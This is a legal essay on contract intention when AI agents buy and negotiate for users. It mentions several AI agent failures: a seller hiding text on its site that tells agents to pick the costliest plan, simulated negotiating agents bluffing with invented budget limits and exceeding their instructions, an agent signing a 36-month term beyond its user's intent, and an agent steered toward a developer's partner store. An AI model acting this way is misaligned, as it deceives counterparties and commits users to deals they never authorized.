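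According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the majority required Quoine to show that the programmer knew, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the algorithm's offer, and acted to take advantage of this. Quoine failed to show this because of Boonen's evidence. Boonen had twice reduced the fallback price, and the trial judge accepted that he chose it mainly to keep the software running and never thought there was a real possibility of anyone paying it. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. The majority upheld the finding that Quoine had breached its contract with B2C2.

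Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the law of mistake had to adapt to computer trading, and that the court should consider how a reasonable trader would have reacted to learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong, so Lord Mance would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades.

Each approach has a serious drawback. Two commentators quoted in the judgment, Low and Mik, pointed out that if only knowledge at the time of contracting counts, anyone who trades by algorithm becomes immune from the doctrine, because nobody is watching. But they also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a mistake that had not yet happened. Lord Mance's approach avoids both problems, but it lets a party undo a trade that the other side made honestly. That seems acceptable for a price 250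 times the market rate, though it would be harder to justify for a price only twice that rate. His approach also has an advantage for autonomous systems, whose programmers may have very little idea what offers the systems will make.

The case also bears on Kerr's fear about the defense of mistake. The Singapore judges considered that defense without first treating the software as an intermediary, so attribution does not automatically rule it out. But the majority required the mistake to concern a term of the contract, and held that a mistaken assumption about the surrounding circumstances does not make a contract void. The super-agent's owner assumed that the program would buy sensibly, which seems more like a mistaken assumption than a mistake about a term, so she might lose even if the supplier knew about her mistake.

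*Quoine* would also have been hard to decide under agency law. The exchange had the power to buy ether for the borrowers at the best available price, which was 10 bitcoin per ether. A court would have had to decide whether the borrowers had consented to any price or only to one that a working market might produce.

### The rule on unexpected actions

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) offers a more direct solution. It is a template for national legislation that UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to prevent attribution. According to the guide, however, attribution only identifies the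 person behind the output, and other rules determine whether that person is liable. Kerr feared that legislators would merge these two steps.

The drafters also considered a rule on the user's state of mind. One suggestion was that this could be shown by how the system was designed and the circumstances in which she put it into operation. That would have brought something like generalized intention into the text. The drafters dropped the idea because legal requirements vary so much between countries, and left the matter to judges.

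Under Article 8, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the counterparty is "not entitled to rely on" an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers systems that work as designed as well as those that malfunction. The guide notes a view expressed during drafting that an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had she known of the action.

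This would protect the super-agent's owner without calling the program an agent or finding a mistaken belief about a term. She could not reasonably have expected the absurd bid, and the supplier knew she had not expected it. The article concerns the particular action, so a general awareness that odd things can happen should not remove her protection, even if it is argued that anyone who uses an unpredictable system should expect surprises.

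*Quoine* would remain difficult. The borrowers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but B2C2's staff did not know of the trades until afterwards. According to the guide, the second condition covers what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. That could mean someone who can see the trade, which would give a result close to Lord Mance's, or someone whose software is running unattended, in which case B2C2 probably keeps its bitcoin.

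Countries need not adopt Article 8. The text that UNCITRAL approved puts the whole article in square brackets, with a footnote explaining that it is for countries that wish to legislate specifically on unexpected actions. Some participants in the drafting thought that existing law could handle the problem and that a separate rule might interfere with existing law.

There is no sign yet that the 2024 Model Law has been widely enacted. UNCITRAL's September 1, 2026 overview of its texts lists no enactments, but it has no column for that law, so some may exist. The Commonwealth has since produced a model law on digital trade that covers automated contracting. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. In a country that adopted Article 7 without Article 8, the super-agent's owner could still turn to the ordinary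 law of mistake, but she would have to show that her misplaced confidence in a program counts as a mistake.

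## What counts as programming when the agent is an AI model

The Singapore court could ask what B2C2's programmer knew because one man had designed the software. An AI agent in 2026 rarely has a programmer in that sense. A laboratory trains a language model, which learns its behavior from examples and feedback instead of rules someone wrote. Another firm may build the model into a product, adding standing instructions and connecting it to shops and payment systems. The user then gives it a goal in ordinary language.

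If intention flows from programming and use, as the comment to UETA puts it, someone must decide who did the programming. The law firm Proskauer points out that the comment seems to assume that the machine's programmer and user want much the same thing. That was a safe assumption for a retailer running its own ordering system, but a developer could build a shopping agent that favors a partner store even when the user would get better value elsewhere.

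The laboratory has the best claim to have programmed the agent, since training determines most of what the agent can do. But the laboratory doesn't intend to buy the goods the agent orders. Gervais and Nay would divide legal responsibility among the developers who shape the system, the firms that control its safeguards and who can use it, the integrators who fit it into a workflow, and the users who decide whether to rely on it. That division makes sense for compensating someone the system has harmed, but a contract of sale needs a buyer, and only the user intends to buy anything.

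Generalized intention still works here because it depends on deployment, but it makes the user responsible for behavior that other firms shaped. She might try to recover her loss from the developer, though Proskauer expects the developer's terms of service to leave most of the risk with her. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* mentions that a court might find a disclaimer too unfair to enforce if it puts all responsibility on users.

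### Instructions in ordinary language

Kerr assumed that programmed instructions would not be ambiguous. This is nearly true of a rule written in code, because the computer will carry it out in one way even if the programmer wanted another. But an instruction in English can have several reasonable meanings, and the model has to choose one.

Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Another user asks for a hotel room in New York City for a conference in lower Manhattan, and the agent books a cheaper one in Queens. The dog food order is a plain error, but the hotel booking fits the words of the request. The user left out something she thought was obvious, as people often do with human assistants.

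It is also hard to say when the programming ends. After the user gives her instruction, the agent may consult her saved settings, read a seller's website and choose a substitute for a product that is out of stock. According to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, assent may be spread across the original delegation, the user's settings, the platform's permissions, the agent's actions, the seller's presentation of terms and the payment authorization. If it is unclear which of these steps mattered legally, the terms of the contract are uncertain too.

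A sensible cutoff for programming is the last instruction or setting that the user supplied. Whatever the agent reads afterwards is information about the market, which it can take into account as a human buyer would. But if a seller hides text on its website telling AI agents to choose the most expensive plan, the seller has written part of the agent's instructions and can't reasonably treat the resulting acceptance as a sign of what the user wanted.

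*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) raises the possibility that intention moves "upstream" to the user's instructions, and compares the prompt to parol evidence, meaning evidence from outside a written contract about what the parties agreed. But the seller has usually never seen the prompt. Under the objective test, a private prompt helps the buyer no more than Hughes's private belief about his oats did. It can show what the user wanted, but it affects the seller only if the seller knew about it or the law makes the agent's authority depend on it.

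### Three years of paper

Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to keep the office supplied with paper for up to $500 a month. The agent finds a supplier that gives a discount for long contracts and signs a 36-month agreement at $480 a month. The monthly price is within the limit, but the agreement commits the firm to paying $17,280 in total. The manager discovers this when the first invoice arrives and wants to cancel. The supplier did not know about her instruction.

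The manager had no specific intention to make this contract. She had decided to buy paper and had set a monthly ceiling, so an order for one month at $480 would have carried out her decision. But she never considered a minimum term. A court can't easily keep the price and remove the term, because the supplier offered that price in return for the term. If the law required a specific intention, the contract would not bind her.

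Generalized intention supports the opposite conclusion. The manager set up the agent to buy paper and presumably meant to honor its purchases, which is enough under Allen and Widdison's wording. But the theory fits this case less easily than the widget sale, because the manager limited her general intention when she wrote the instruction. If she meant to honor only purchases that followed the instruction, a court has to interpret the instruction, and the theory provides no method for doing so.

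Kerr's authority test at least addresses the right question. The supplier would argue that keeping an office in paper is a continuing job and that $480 is less than $500. The manager would reply that a monthly budget suggests monthly decisions, and that a new assistant would have checked before committing the firm to almost 35 times the figure she mentioned. Her reading seems better, so the agent probably lacked actual authority. The firm might still be liable under apparent authority if, for example, it had told the supplier that the agent handled its purchasing. Otherwise the supplier has only the agent's own messages, which are not enough because apparent authority has to come from something the firm did.

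The law of mistake gives the manager little help. Giancaspro, in *I, Contract*, considers whether a party can plead mistake when an autonomous program makes an unintended or irrational decision. A discounted three-year contract may be unintended, but it is not irrational, and this supplier had no reason to suspect a problem.

The UNCITRAL rule would probably bind the firm to the contract too. Article 7 attributes the agent's acceptance to the firm. To rely on Article 8, the manager would have to show that she could not reasonably have expected a 36-month term and that the supplier knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. She has a fair argument on the first point but not on the second, since long supply contracts are not unusual for a business.

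The tests that release the manager leave the loss with a supplier who did nothing wrong. The manager could have added "don't sign anything longer than a month," which is a good reason to make her firm bear the loss.

### If the supplier knew

Now suppose the supplier knew the manager wanted no long commitment, because she had told its salesperson that morning. When the agent asks for terms, the supplier offers the 36-month contract anyway.

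Generalized intention alone still binds the firm, because the manager's intention has not changed. This can't be right, since reliance gives no reason to protect a supplier who knew the deal was unwanted. The theory needs a limit based on what the other side knew, and that limit must come from something other than the intention.

Apparent authority no longer applies, because the supplier no longer has a reasonable belief to protect. The manager could plausibly claim mistake, and she is in a better position than the owner of Kerr's super-agent because the length of a contract is one of its terms. But she had no belief about this contract when the agent made it, so a court following the majority in *Quoine* might decide that her only mistake was to trust the agent.

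Article 8 fits these facts best. The supplier knew what the manager wanted, which is strong evidence that it knew she did not expect a three-year commitment. It could still argue that anyone who gives an AI agent a vague instruction should expect the agent to fill the gaps. That argument deserves little weight here, because the supplier knew how the manager would have filled this gap.

### Where the scholars put the intention

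Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, rejected the idea that a general intention is enough. She was mainly concerned with "black box" algorithms, whose decisions people can't work out in advance. In her view, the law requires an outward sign of intention to accept particular terms, not just a wish to make some kind of contract. An instruction such as "do it if it is within my business interest" would be too vague.

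Scholz also challenged the comparison with unread contracts. A person who signs a form without reading it chooses to remain ignorant of terms that already exist, whereas a firm that deploys a black-box algorithm does so before any terms are fixed. She accepted that two people can agree to pay a price that an algorithm will calculate later, because they have already chosen to be bound. Her objection applies when the algorithm also determines whether to enter a contract.

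On this view, the manager's prompt contains no intention to buy paper for three years. Scholz would treat the algorithm as a "constructive agent," which has no legal personality but can bind a firm that authorizes or ratifies its contracts. She expected ratification to be more common, since few firms could authorize every possible decision in enough detail. The firm's intention would then arise after the agent had acted, when the manager learned of the contract and chose to keep it.

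Scholz suggested that firms could show their intention by monitoring the algorithm in real time, insuring against its unpredictability or having a person approve each transaction. Human approval would show intention, but a person would then have made the contract. Insurance shows only that the firm knew something might go wrong, which is much closer to generalized intention than to knowledge of a particular deal.

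A firm can also ratify terms almost by accident. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* describes a purchasing agent that completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring the buyer to cover some of its suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. The firm may then have ratified terms that nobody there had read, and a court may suspect that the firm preferred not to know. The office manager would run a similar risk if she kept accepting paper for several months before reading the contract.

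Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, thinks it is misguided to search for a mental state behind the software. She argues that contract law is neutral about technology and is generally concerned with the output of a computation, however complex the program. The manager's intention would therefore be found in the acceptance the supplier received. This makes the original example easy to resolve, and it leaves room for a different answer when the supplier knew the acceptance didn't reflect the manager's wishes.

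In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) questions whether agency law adds anything. She is reviewing an article by Deborah DeMott, the sole reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, who regards an AI agent as an instrument of its user but thinks apparent authority could still help to establish liability. Mik replies that the user of a tool is liable even without apparent authority, and that customers may not see the tool and its user as separate entities. For example, a shopper using a bot on Amazon's website thinks she is dealing with Amazon.

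DeMott also sees a risk in borrowing too much from agency law, which normally treats a principal as knowing the important facts her agent knows. If that rule applied to AI, a court might treat the office manager as knowing about the 36-month term because the agent had processed it. She would then find it very hard to plead mistake. That result would work against one of Kerr's reasons for treating software as an intermediary, which was to preserve that defense.

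Gervais and Nay find the user's intention in her decision to deploy the system for transactions. On their view of legal intent, a court can attribute intention to the manager without finding that she thought about three-year contracts. They ask whether she outwardly showed an intention to authorize "the type of transaction at issue." If she did, the agent's freedom to choose the terms would strengthen the case against her, because people who delegate discretion normally bear the risk of how others use it.

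This is a modern form of generalized intention, and it has the same problem of where to draw the boundaries. The firm has a contract if the type of transaction is "buying paper," but probably doesn't if it is "signing three-year supply agreements." Gervais and Nay also argue that users are often better placed than their counterparties to understand the systems they deploy. That is plausible for a bank with its own engineers, but an office manager may know no more about the model than the paper supplier does.

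James Toomey, whose article Hoffman discusses, takes the opposite view from Mik. He imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. This looks like a contract to an onlooker, but Toomey thinks it would be absurd to enforce it when no person meant anything by the exchange. He concludes that the objective test is a way of finding out what people agreed while guarding against lies. Hoffman sympathizes with the theory but thinks the example is too easy. In the disputes he expects, as with the paper contract, people will have authorized the agent but not the transaction, and someone will have shipped goods in reliance on it.

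### One hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay also ran a simulation that suggests such gaps will be common. They had two AI agents negotiate a software license in 100 sessions with different starting conditions. They told one agent to minimize cost, keep its options open and obtain access to the source code, and the other to maximize revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither agent had a contract template or a negotiating script.

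Every session ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. The agents produced terms that were not in their instructions. They also bluffed by inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints.

Gervais and Nay take the steady rate of agreement as a sign of purposeful, reliable behavior, but it could also be a warning, since a buyer sometimes needs an agent to refuse a deal. The trial was a simulation with no real money or goods, and an AI coding system designed and ran most of it with little human steering, so it can't show how often agents will make bad purchases in practice. But it shows that an agent can go beyond its instructions without malfunctioning. Unforeseen terms arose as part of ordinary negotiation in the trial, rather than through the kind of rare accident in Kerr's example.

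### Writing the instruction down

Some payment systems are now designed to make the user's advance intention easier to prove. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's instructions in "mandates." The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that can also show third parties the limits of an agent's purchasing authority. Private organizations are setting many of the rules for these systems. *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (International Business Times, August 2026) reported that a 40-member industry body governed the standard AI agents use to spend money, while the US government had issued no rules of its own.

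A reliable record would settle arguments about what the manager told her agent but not about what she meant, because "up to $500 a month" is as ambiguous in a signed record as in a chat window. Showing the record to the supplier would have a bigger legal effect. If it says "no commitment longer than one month," a supplier who reads it is in much the same position as the one whose salesperson heard this from the manager. If it gives only the monthly limit, the supplier can point out that its price was below that limit.

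Another approach is to add a fixed rule to the agent's more flexible instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an agent that must act "as a good agent" but must also ask its user five times a day how many movie tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. The manager could similarly require the agent to ask before accepting any minimum term. This would restore a little programming in the old sense, but only for problems she had anticipated.

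### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether a contract made by an AI agent binds its user. The closest decisions, such as *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), concern other questions. In that case, a customer relied on a refund that a chatbot had promised, contrary to the airline's published policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this, treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to find an intention to contract.

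The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) concerned Perplexity's AI assistant, which shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon argued that Perplexity was accessing its computers without permission, and a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. At the appeal hearing in June 2026, according to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4 the court lifted the order without needing to answer him, reasoning that the assistant was a tool and that the person accessing Amazon was the user. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges said there was little or no case law on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. They limited their decision to computer access under the statutes before them and said they were not creating a new legal regime for agentic AI.

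The reasoning still supports looking to the user's decision to deploy the agent. But JOLT Digest explains that the court relied on the assistant's local architecture to treat the software as an extension of the user. The district court had instead treated Perplexity as a separate actor, like a friend sent to do the shopping. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider that does more to help its users might cross an undefined line and become the legally relevant actor. If courts applied that approach to contracts, who had bought the paper could depend on where the software ran, which neither the manager nor the supplier would have any reason to think about.
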